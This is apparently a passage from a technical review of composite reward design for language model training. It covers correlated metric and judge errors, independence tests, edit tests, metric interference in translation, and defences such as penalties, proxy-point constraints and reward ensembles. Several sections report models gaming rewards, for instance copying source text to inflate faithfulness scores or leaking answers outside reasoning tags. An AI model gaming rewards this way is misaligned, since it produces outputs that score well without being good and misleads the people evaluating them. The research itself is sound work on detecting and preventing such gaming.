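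Using models from different companies evidently doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between strong and weak models, so combining them gave more independence. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. The independence gained by adding weaker judges therefore doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate.

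Two larger comparisons of models support this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that language model judges favour models similar to themselves.

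Noise in the human labels probably inflates some of these figures. In another of their datasets, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and calculated each model's error as its rating minus a human's. Every model's error includes the same human rating, which is the contamination Afrin and Shihab describe. The estimated correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies is therefore likely too high.

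This problem especially affects strong judges, because wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose several judges are each right 96.7% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.56. Those are the values Hossain and colleagues measured for the three strongest models. They found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would make little difference. The true correlation between strong judges may well be substantial, and carefully rechecked labels would give a better estimate of it.

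All these studies compare models that perform the same task, so a designer who combines a perplexity score with a faithfulness check still has to test whether those two are independent.

### Dependence that a correlation misses

A partial correlation can be zero even when one metric's error completely determines the other's. Suppose the amount of copying, $S$, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the first metric's error is $S$, and the second's is $S^2-1$. The second metric then gives too high a score to texts that copy either very much or very little. The two errors are uncorrelated because high values of the second occur equally often with high and low values of the first.

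The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, can detect such patterns. It measures whether outputs that are similar on one variable tend to be similar on the other. A kernel function turns the difference between two outputs into a similarity, for example $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2h^2}$, where $h$ sets how close counts as similar. For $m$ outputs, let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the tables of similarities on the two variables, after subtracting row and column averages. Then

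$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L),$$

which multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and averages the products. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains that with a suitable kernel the population value is zero only if the variables are independent, whereas a linear kernel detects only linear relationships.

A permutation test shows whether a measured HSIC value is larger than chance would produce. The designer shuffles one variable's values among the outputs many times, recalculates HSIC after each shuffle and compares the original HSIC with the results. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that the test is valid for samples of any finite size.

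Simple shuffling only tests whether the scores are independent. Testing whether they are independent given quality is much harder. Shah and Peters prove that when quality is continuous, no useful test exists without further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because tiny differences in quality, say in the tenth decimal place, could account for everything the metrics have in common, and no finite sample can rule that out.

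In practice it is reasonable to assume that a metric's average score changes smoothly with quality. Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on this kind of assumption, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts each metric from quality with any suitable regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each output to get $R_i$, and computes

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}.$$

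If the metrics are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 suggest shared error. The regressions can be curved, which helps with faithfulness checks whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because a straight-line adjustment would leave some of the effect of quality in both metrics. But the test uses only the average product of the two errors, so it would miss the dependence in the example with $S$ and $S^2-1$.

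Shah and Peters point out that if the variable held constant takes only a few values, one can test for ordinary independence within each value and combine the results. Using five-point ratings this way to get round the theorem would test only whether text metrics are independent given the rating. Outputs that all received a 4 still differ in true quality, so two good metrics will correlate among them just as they do in world A.

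### Which outputs to compare

The same two metrics can have quite different correlations across systems, across prompts and among outputs to a single prompt. GRPO and best-of-n selection compare outputs to the same prompt, so for a composite reward only the last kind matters directly. The covariance over a whole dataset mixes prompts $x$ with outputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M_1,M_2)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[M_1\mid x],E[M_2\mid x]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(M_1,M_2\mid x)\big].$$

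Suppose three quarters of each metric's variance lies between prompts. If two metrics' prompt averages correlate at 0.9 and their scores for outputs to the same prompt correlate at −0.1, the overall correlation is $0.75\times0.9-0.25\times0.1=0.65$, although the metrics barely overlap within prompts, where training uses them. If the two correlations are −0.2 and 0.8 instead, the overall correlation is 0.05, and a serious overlap within prompts goes unnoticed.

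Real scores can also vary mostly between prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

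The remedy is to collect several outputs per prompt and subtract each prompt's average from the metrics and the ratings before correlating them. Subtracting the averages removes much of the true variation in quality but leaves the noise in the ratings, so the noise becomes a bigger problem. If 80% of the variation in true quality lies between prompts, a rating with an overall reliability of 0.67 has a reliability of only $0.2/(0.2+0.5)=0.29$ within prompts. The designer would need to average ratings from about six independent raters per output to raise it to 0.7.

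Correlations across systems, like those in the *SummEval* matrix, are even less informative about training because they depend on which systems are in the collection. Durmus and colleagues found this when they restricted their collection to abstractive, faithful systems.

The quality of the sampled outputs also matters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward. They measured how well a reward model's accuracy on various test sets predicted the result of optimising it. For best-of-n, the most informative test sets compared middling responses with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, the best test sets compared top responses with middling ones. They measured accuracy, not correlated errors, but in reinforcement learning the errors that metrics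 share are probably also most important on the best outputs.

However, testing only the selected outputs would hide much of the overlap between metrics. If two normally distributed metrics correlate at 0.67 among all candidates, they correlate at only about 0.2 among the winners of best-of-16 selection on their sum. This happens because an output can win with a modest score on one metric if it scores very high on the other.

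Training also changes the correlations. In the shared-artefact model, the metrics correlate at 0.67 when the variance of copying is 1. If training pushes every output towards heavy copying and the variance falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.33. If all outputs copy equally, it is zero. A designer who tracked only this correlation would think the metrics were becoming more independent while copying was inflating both as much as it could. The designer also needs to track the average amount of copying and collect new human ratings of the trained model's outputs.

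## Testing independence by changing the text or optimising one metric

Existing scores show which features occur together in the starting policy's outputs, but optimisation can produce text that has one of those features without the others. Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the share of the possible gain in true reward that optimisation achieves. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

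Experiments can approximate the effects of optimisation more closely. A designer can edit texts to change the amount of copying while keeping support the same, or optimise one metric and see what else changes.

### Editing copying and support separately

The edit test needs four versions of an answer to each prompt. For the question about children, they could be:

| | Copied | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
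| Supported | Children should not take this medicine | This drug isn't suitable for a child |
| Unsupported | Children should take one tablet twice a day | A child can have two pills daily |

The copied, unsupported version is the hardest to write, because it has to make a false statement in the source's own words. Joining fragments of different source sentences often works. The four versions should be about the same length, since length confounds metrics too, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out.

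The next table gives invented average scores over many prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Metric | Copied, supported | Paraphrased, supported | Copied, unsupported | Paraphrased, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness check | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Language score | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Sum | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.03 |

A metric's copying effect is the average gain from copying with support held fixed, and its support effect is the reverse. For the faithfulness check,

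$$\text{copying effect}=\frac{(0.95-0.80)+(0.70-0.30)}{2}=0.275,\qquad \text{support effect}=\frac{(0.95-0.70)+(0.80-0.30)}{2}=0.375.$$

For the language score, the copying effect is 0.15 and the support effect is 0.02. Both metrics therefore reward copying, and their sum gives a slightly larger reward for copying (0.425) than for support (0.395).

The faithfulness check alone ranks the true paraphrase above the false copy, 0.80 to 0.70. Adding the language score reverses that order, with totals of 1.55 and 1.58, so the composite gets the most important comparison wrong. Giving the faithfulness check more than about 57% of the weight restores the right order, but only by a small margin.

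The average also hides where the faithfulness check goes wrong. Copying adds 0.40 to the score of an unsupported answer but only 0.15 to that of a supported one, though part of that difference may arise because supported answers already score close to 1. The effect of copying on the language score may not be an error, since the source may read better than the paraphrase. People could test this by rating the fluency of the four versions, but the composite rewards copying whatever they find.

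Each prompt gives its own estimate of the copying effect. If these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 100 prompts gives the mean effect to within about 0.06. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.15, but detecting one of 0.02 would take nearly 900 prompts. If training will normalise the components separately, the designer should also divide each effect by the metric's usual spread within a prompt, because normalisation will rescale the effect in the same way.

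### Edit tests of real metrics

Researchers have tested metrics for years by editing texts, mostly changing one thing at a time. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) provides 34 kinds of edit, each aimed at one criterion, for six generation tasks. For example, dropping words such as "the" and "of" should lower a fluency score. The same edit could show whether a faithfulness check also reacts to bad grammar. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used synthetic errors and found that MAUVE, a metric built on GPT-2, is insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text.

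*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tests faithfulness checks on human-written summaries that GPT-4o edited in seven ways meant to preserve their factual consistency. The table shows average scores for three of those edits on 351 summaries of legal judgments.

| Check | Original | Paraphrased | Source sentence added | Reworded with negations |
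|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and BARTScore scores by between 27% and 44%. The scores fell much less on summaries of computer science papers and science fiction, so a designer should run the test on the kind of source the system will use.

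MiniCheck hardly reacted to paraphrasing, but when Pham and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter version as a reward, it accepted copied sentences more often than authored ones. The two results are compatible because the paraphrasing edit only replaces one wording with another, and the original human-written summary needn't be a verbatim copy. Training, however, can push a model to copy verbatim. The copied cells of an edit test should therefore contain verbatim copies.

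The added sentence mostly tests how much one high score dilutes the lower ones in an average. A legal summary has 4.2 sentences on average, so one extra sentence with a perfect score would raise AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.61 even if the metric had no bias towards copying. The observed rise, to 0.58, is smaller.

The negation results show why people need to check the edits. An automatic test flagged 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original, compared with at most 3% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this partly to the test checking sentences in isolation. But in one of their printed examples, the original says that certain neural solvers learn from observations, and the edited version says that they don't, so the low scores for negated summaries may be partly correct. Some of the drop is probably due to the negated wording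 itself, since Ramprasad and Wallace also found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to negated rewordings that kept the meaning.

Other tests vary the amount of error instead. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) start from a correct answer and add errors in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step changes July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and by the last step the answer states that the colonies escaped Spanish rule. A good metric's score should fall at every step. Scores tracked the errors better when a method split answers into claims and compared each with the reference than when language models were asked for a direct verdict. Their review also describes FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 altered answers on which language model judges missed more than half of the quality drops on average.

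To validate the edits, two evaluators compared machine-made versions with expert-written ones for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. They rated 85% of the 100 pairs as ties. A tie could mean accepting both versions or rejecting both, so this is weaker support than it seems. BUMP, an earlier benchmark, relied on 889 human-written pairs because model-made errors differ systematically from human ones.

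An edit test detects only the artefacts that someone thought to vary, so it would miss unexpected ones, such as the overuse of "conduct" in Pang and colleagues' translations.

### Optimising one metric and measuring the rest

An optimiser will look for artefacts that the designer didn't think of. The cheapest way to use one as a test is best-of-n selection:

1. Draw, say, 16 outputs for each of several hundred prompts from the starting policy.
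2. Score every output on every component, and measure known artefacts such as density, length and refusals.
3. For each component in turn, pick its highest-scoring output for every prompt.
4. Compare these winners with a random output to the same prompt, on all the components, the artefacts and a held-out evaluator.

A short training run on each component alone takes more compute, but it can lead to outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. Li and colleagues' drift probes are training runs of this kind, so a designer who has run them can also score the resulting outputs on the other components.

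The table shows how to read the result when the designer optimises component A and watches component B.

| B | Artefact | Held-out evaluator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Shared artefact |
| Rises | Flat | Rises | Shared quality |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Some of both |
| Falls | Any | Any | Conflict |
| Flat | Any | Any | Little overlap at this pressure |

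When selecting on one metric raises another, the size of the rise doesn't show whether the two share a quality or an artefact. In world A from the last section, where two metrics share only quality, best-of-16 selection on one metric raises the other by $0.67\times1.77=1.18$ standard deviations and quality by 1.45. In world B, where they share only copying, the other metric also rises by 1.18, but copying rises by 1.45 and quality doesn't change. If copying and the held-out evaluator's score both rise, comparing outputs with the same amount of copying shows how much of the gain in that score remains.

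### Metric interference in machine translation

Researchers have run this kind of test most thoroughly in machine translation, often with a selection method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The metrics there usually compare a translation with a human reference, which a system doesn't have when it translates a new sentence. MBR decoding uses the model's own samples as stand-ins. It scores each candidate $h$ against a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of sampled translations with a metric $u$ and keeps the one with the highest average:

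$$h^*=\arg\max_{h}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}u(h,y).$$

Suppose the metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C, so A is selected as the closest to a consensus. Comparing every candidate with every sample takes a lot of computation. It requires 400 comparisons per sentence with 20 of each, and 16,384 with 128 of each.

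*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or related ones, both to influence a system's outputs and to evaluate them. The paper studies two cases, training data filtering and MBR decoding.

The data-filtering experiment compared versions of a small model, Gemma-2B, each trained on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. The examples were either chosen at random or were those that scored highest on one of three metrics (COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX). For English-to-Chinese translation, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric. The filtered models also beat the random one on nearly all the metrics, including chrF and BLEU, which count letter and word sequences shared with a human reference. The improvement over random data therefore looks real, but we can't tell from the scores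 which filter was best.

Data filtering affects the outputs only indirectly, and metrics didn't always give better scores to models trained on the data they had selected. On English to German, xCOMET gave 63.0 to the model trained on its own selection and 69.7 to the one trained on COMETKiwi's. On German to English, MetricX gave the model trained on its own selection a worse score than the one trained on random data.

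MBR decoding had stronger effects. The table shows results for the translation model Tower-v2-7B on English to Chinese, with 20 candidates per sentence. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. COMET, like BLEURT, is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings.

| Selection by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
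| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

COMET and BLEURT have a rank correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same sentence, but selecting translations by either metric gave a slightly lower score on the other than greedy decoding did. On the other three language pairs, selecting by either metric raised both scores. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Even selecting by BLEU gave a lower BLEU score than greedy decoding, probably because a greedy translation is better than the average sampled one. A randomly chosen candidate is a cleaner baseline than the greedy translation.

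Language model judges behaved similarly. On Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly raised that of a second judge, InstructScore. These two scores alone would have suggested an improvement, even though COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

The distortion varies between translations, which averages don't show. When Pombal and colleagues compared a larger Tower model with the 7B model, both using greedy decoding, chrF and COMET agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET selection with greedy decoding, the two metrics agreed on about 63%, and in roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly. COMET scores were similarly distorted relative to human ratings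 in data from the WMT24 translation competition, where a Tower system with COMET selection came first in every language pair on automatic metrics but not in human ratings.

### Correcting the distorted scores

Their remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the score the interfering metric would have given without interference. A regression model learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations by a system that COMET didn't influence. Its predictions then replace the real COMET scores for the affected system's translations.

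MintAdjust was tested on 11 language pairs. Each metric was graded on how closely the confidence that one system beats another, calculated from the metric's scores, matched the confidence calculated from human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Over all systems, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET 0.8277, so the correction made practically no difference. Among the best systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. A version built from reference-based metrics alone reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 variants compared on the same test data.

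Switching to another neural metric didn't help either. COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all scored between 0.820 and 0.822, slightly below the metric used for selection. MintAdjust has a related limit, because its inputs can share COMET's errors.

### A related metric is not an independent check

Human ratings give the clearest evidence that optimising one metric can raise others without improving the text. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used one metric at a time to choose among 128 translations generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Choosing by MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised one version of xCOMET from 82.3 to 85.5 and one of COMETKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0. In professional-style error annotation, human raters found translations chosen by a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding.

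They suggest that the selection may favour fluent but inaccurate translations, the failure a designer would fear most in the leaflet task. Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding, so the result may not hold for every model. Metrics of a different kind can also mislead. Under MetricX selection, chrF fell sharply, from 57.2 to 50.3, even though people considered the translations about as good.

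The starting model also matters. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) applied COMET selection to a much weaker translation model on English to German. COMET rose by 8.0 points, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5. With Tower-v2-7B on the same language pair, COMET selection had lowered chrF by about 1.3. The weaker model probably makes more real errors for selection to remove, although the two studies also used different test sets and baselines.

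Soetedjo and colleagues also found that noise from too few samples can make two metrics appear to conflict. Selecting translations by chrF lowered COMET by 1.5 points when chrF compared each candidate with only four sampled translations, but raised COMET by 0.6 points when it compared each candidate with 256.

### Choosing a held-out evaluator

A useful held-out evaluator relies on different evidence from the reward's components, as the collapse into vacuous sentences in Pham and colleagues' experiments showed. For the leaflet, the designer could write a few hundred questions with known answers, such as "no" for the child, and check whether each output gives the right answer.

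Any automatic evaluator should pass the edit test first, with a large support effect and a copying effect near zero. QuestEval, which Ryu and colleagues used as a held-out metric, might fail, because Ramprasad and Wallace found no meaningful rise in its score when people corrected the factual errors in a summary. The designer also shouldn't use the evaluator to choose weights or decide when to stop training, because that is optimisation too.

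A best-of-16 test on 500 prompts requires 8,000 generated texts, which are cheap to produce. Human ratings are the main expense. With two components, people would rate three outputs per prompt (a random one and the one each component scores highest), or 1,500 in total. If each condition uses different prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 90% to 85% requires about 680 rated outputs per condition. Using the same prompts in every condition reduces that number if answers to hard prompts tend to fail in all of them.

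For each of six language pairs, Kovacs and colleagues rated 11 to 15 translations of each of 400 source segments, or 4,400 to 6,000 annotations per pair. One person rated all the translations of a segment, so a strict rater couldn't put one system at a disadvantage.

Human raters can also reward an artefact, for instance by trusting an answer because they recognise its wording from the source. The designer can measure this by showing raters the four versions from the edit test in random order and calculating the copying effect from their ratings.

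## Combining metrics so that no single one can be pushed too far

Composite rewards can work, especially when the designer knows what the main score misses and adds a component to correct it. Other methods require less knowledge of the faults and limit how far training can push each component or move the model.

### Composites that worked

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small models to answer multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The prompt told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Earlier work had found that models rewarded only for correct answers sometimes skipped the reasoning or wrote it outside the tags. Tarek and Beheshti therefore subtracted a penalty for each fault:

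$$R=R_{\text{correct}}-0.5\,P_{\text{leak}}-0.3\,P_{\text{format}}.$$

The leak penalty applies when the text inside the reasoning tags closely resembles a phrase such as "the correct answer is". The format penalty subtracts a fixed amount when a response has too many words before the reasoning. Each penalty is zero when its fault is absent, so a model that already avoids the fault can't use that penalty to raise its reward further.

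The table shows results on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 health questions from another. A response counts as a violation if the penalties' detectors flag it.

| Model and training | Accuracy, same source (%) | Violations (%) | Accuracy, new source (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen, without penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
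| Llama, none | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, without penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama, with penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but on the new source Llama had more violations and lower accuracy with them than without them. The same detectors set the penalties and count the violations, so a model that learned to give the answer away in different words would appear to have no violations. This kind of composite protects against a shared artefact only if the designer has identified it, and even then the model may find another shortcut, as the copy penalty in Pham and colleagues' experiments showed.

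Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward entirely from simple features: the response's length (in hundreds of words), the share of its three-word sequences that are unique, and its relevance to the question according to a retrieval model. They multiplied these features instead of adding them. Their goal was for scores from a much stronger 34-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold standard, to rise steadily during training. For questions with a fixed answer, the final version dropped length and measured similarity to a reference answer.

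They trained 7-billion-parameter models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO that uses a separate model to estimate how good an output is, instead of comparing outputs within a group. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward and the gold score over training on two datasets.

| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × uniqueness | 0.05 | 0.63 |
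| Length × uniqueness × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| With the rule for fixed answers | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Neither length nor relevance raised the gold score alone, but the combination did. Each correlation is based on only about ten checkpoints, though, and a high correlation doesn't rule out worse performance on other tasks. On AlpacaFarm, the three-feature product lowered the model's score on a set of other language tasks from 34.9 to 22.6, while the final version kept it at 34.9.

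Kim and Seo found that multiplying metrics worked better than adding them. Suppose a 200-word response has only one unique three-word sequence in five, while a 100-word response has no repetition. With length measured in hundreds of words and added to uniqueness, the repetitive response scores higher, 2.2 to 2. When the two metrics are multiplied, the clean response scores higher, 1 to 0.4. Multiplication also prevents a metric from dominating because of its units. Measuring length in single words would multiply every product by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged, but it would make length dominate a sum. Multiplication doesn't help when the metrics share an artefact, because text that raises every factor raises the product even more.

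### Stopping each component at its proxy point

If a component is useful only up to a certain level, training could stop increasing it once it reaches that level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they believe is the first study of overoptimisation in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures overlap with the real next line and gives credit for synonyms. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the generated and real lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

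They call the level at which raising a reward starts to lower true performance its proxy point. When they trained on METEOR or intent alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then used the same runs to fit a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points found for each reward alone.

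Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards. This is plausible because training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so the separate runs follow only particular paths across the surface. But they studied only one pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation. Uncorrelated rewards could also have a different joint optimum if the best level of one depended on the level of the other.

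Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the starting policy $\pi_0$ while requiring each component's average $J_i(\pi)$ to equal its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\max_\pi\;-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)=\theta_i\ \text{for every }i.$$

Each component has a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training:

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,\big(\theta_i-J_i(\pi)\big).$$

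With a step size $\eta$ of 5 and a target of 0.48, an intent score of 0.44 raises the weight by 0.2 and a score of 0.52 lowers it by 0.2. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. Every component has a target here, whereas Li and colleagues' Lagrangian rule, which failed to protect correctness, set one only for the easy reward.

This method had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of a version that set only minimum levels. Both beat a weighted sum whose weights the researchers tuned in ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse, and the joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones. The method also held up better than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as long.

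The evidence is limited because the "true" performance was an average of other automatic metrics, three for word overlap and three for diversity and length. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold, not to model human preferences. The experiment also used this average both to set the targets and to judge the outcome. It therefore shows that the method can steer towards a known optimum, but not that people would prefer the resulting text.

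Finding the optimum requires repeated access to the ground truth. A version that uses less computation has a search algorithm adjust the targets during a single training run, moving them towards values that have given better evaluation scores. But if human raters provide the ground truth, each new set of targets would still need another round of ratings.

Proxy points address takeover because training stops pushing a component once it reaches its target and gives more weight to components below theirs. They are much less effective against a shared artefact. In the earlier linear model, a metric equals $Q+2S$ plus noise, where $Q$ is quality and $S$ is copying, so an average score of 2 can come from two units of quality or one unit of copying. A target limits how much copying can raise the score, but training can still reach the target by copying instead of improving quality.

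In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found a problem of this kind when they adapted the method to a 7-billion-parameter model and a single learned reward. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. They conclude that the proxy reward alone may not indicate when overoptimisation begins. They were comparing the method with their own, and they used only one reward, so the experiment did not test a composite. Still, their result suggests that designers who use proxy points should keep checking a held-out evaluator after the scores reach their targets.

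### Taking the mean or the worst case of several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

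Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all give another answer 0.6. Both answers have a mean of 0.6. The worst-case rule gives the first answer 0.1 and the second 0.6, while the variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ gives them 0.54 and 0.6. Both rules reduce the reward for an answer that only some of the models overrate.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, they found no overoptimisation with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but they did find it with the mean when labels were flipped. All three rules led to a higher final gold score than a single reward model, by about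 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones.

Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Models that differ only in their random seeds have partly different accidental errors, and a cautious rule can filter those out. It can't filter out an error they share. If every member's score is $Q+2S+e_i$, then

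$$\min_i(Q+2S+e_i)=Q+2S+\min_i e_i,$$

so the artefact $S$ keeps its full influence. The variance penalty doesn't affect it either, because the members' disagreement comes only from the noise $e_i$. Copied text that every faithfulness check overrates would pass both rules.

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Dai and colleagues found that overoptimisation still occurred with ensembles of four larger reward models. They suggest that all four models may overestimate the same unfamiliar responses.

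Ensembles of this kind contain several estimates of one quality, so there is usually little risk that the same estimate will always set the minimum. But applying the worst-case rule to metrics that measure different qualities can create that risk. If language scores range from 0.7 to 0.9 and faithfulness scores from 0.3 to 0.6, the minimum is always the faithfulness score, and the language score has no influence. To prevent this, the designer would have to put the two on a common scale. Even then, the minimum can fail, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

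### Paying less for a component that is already high

A gentler option is to let each component's reward level off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They pass each score through a log-sigmoid function before adding:

$$R=\sum_i\log\sigma(R_i-b_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in Verma's gate, rising from 0 to 1, and $b_i$ is a reference score that the designer considers good enough. An extra unit of score adds nearly one unit of reward when the score is far below the reference, and almost nothing when it is far above.

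Suppose one answer is 3 units above the reference for language and 1 unit below it for faithfulness, while another is 1 unit above on both. Both sum to 2, but after the transformation the first scores −1.36 and the second −0.63, so the balanced answer ranks higher. Raising the first answer's faithfulness by one unit would add 0.62 to its score, about 20 times as much as raising its language by one unit.

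For a reward model trained on pairs of outputs, $\sigma(R_i-b_i)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the output to one with score $b_i$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, so the total is the log-probability that the output is better on every component, provided the judgements are independent. A perplexity score or a readability formula has no such interpretation, and the designer would have to choose its scale as well as its reference.

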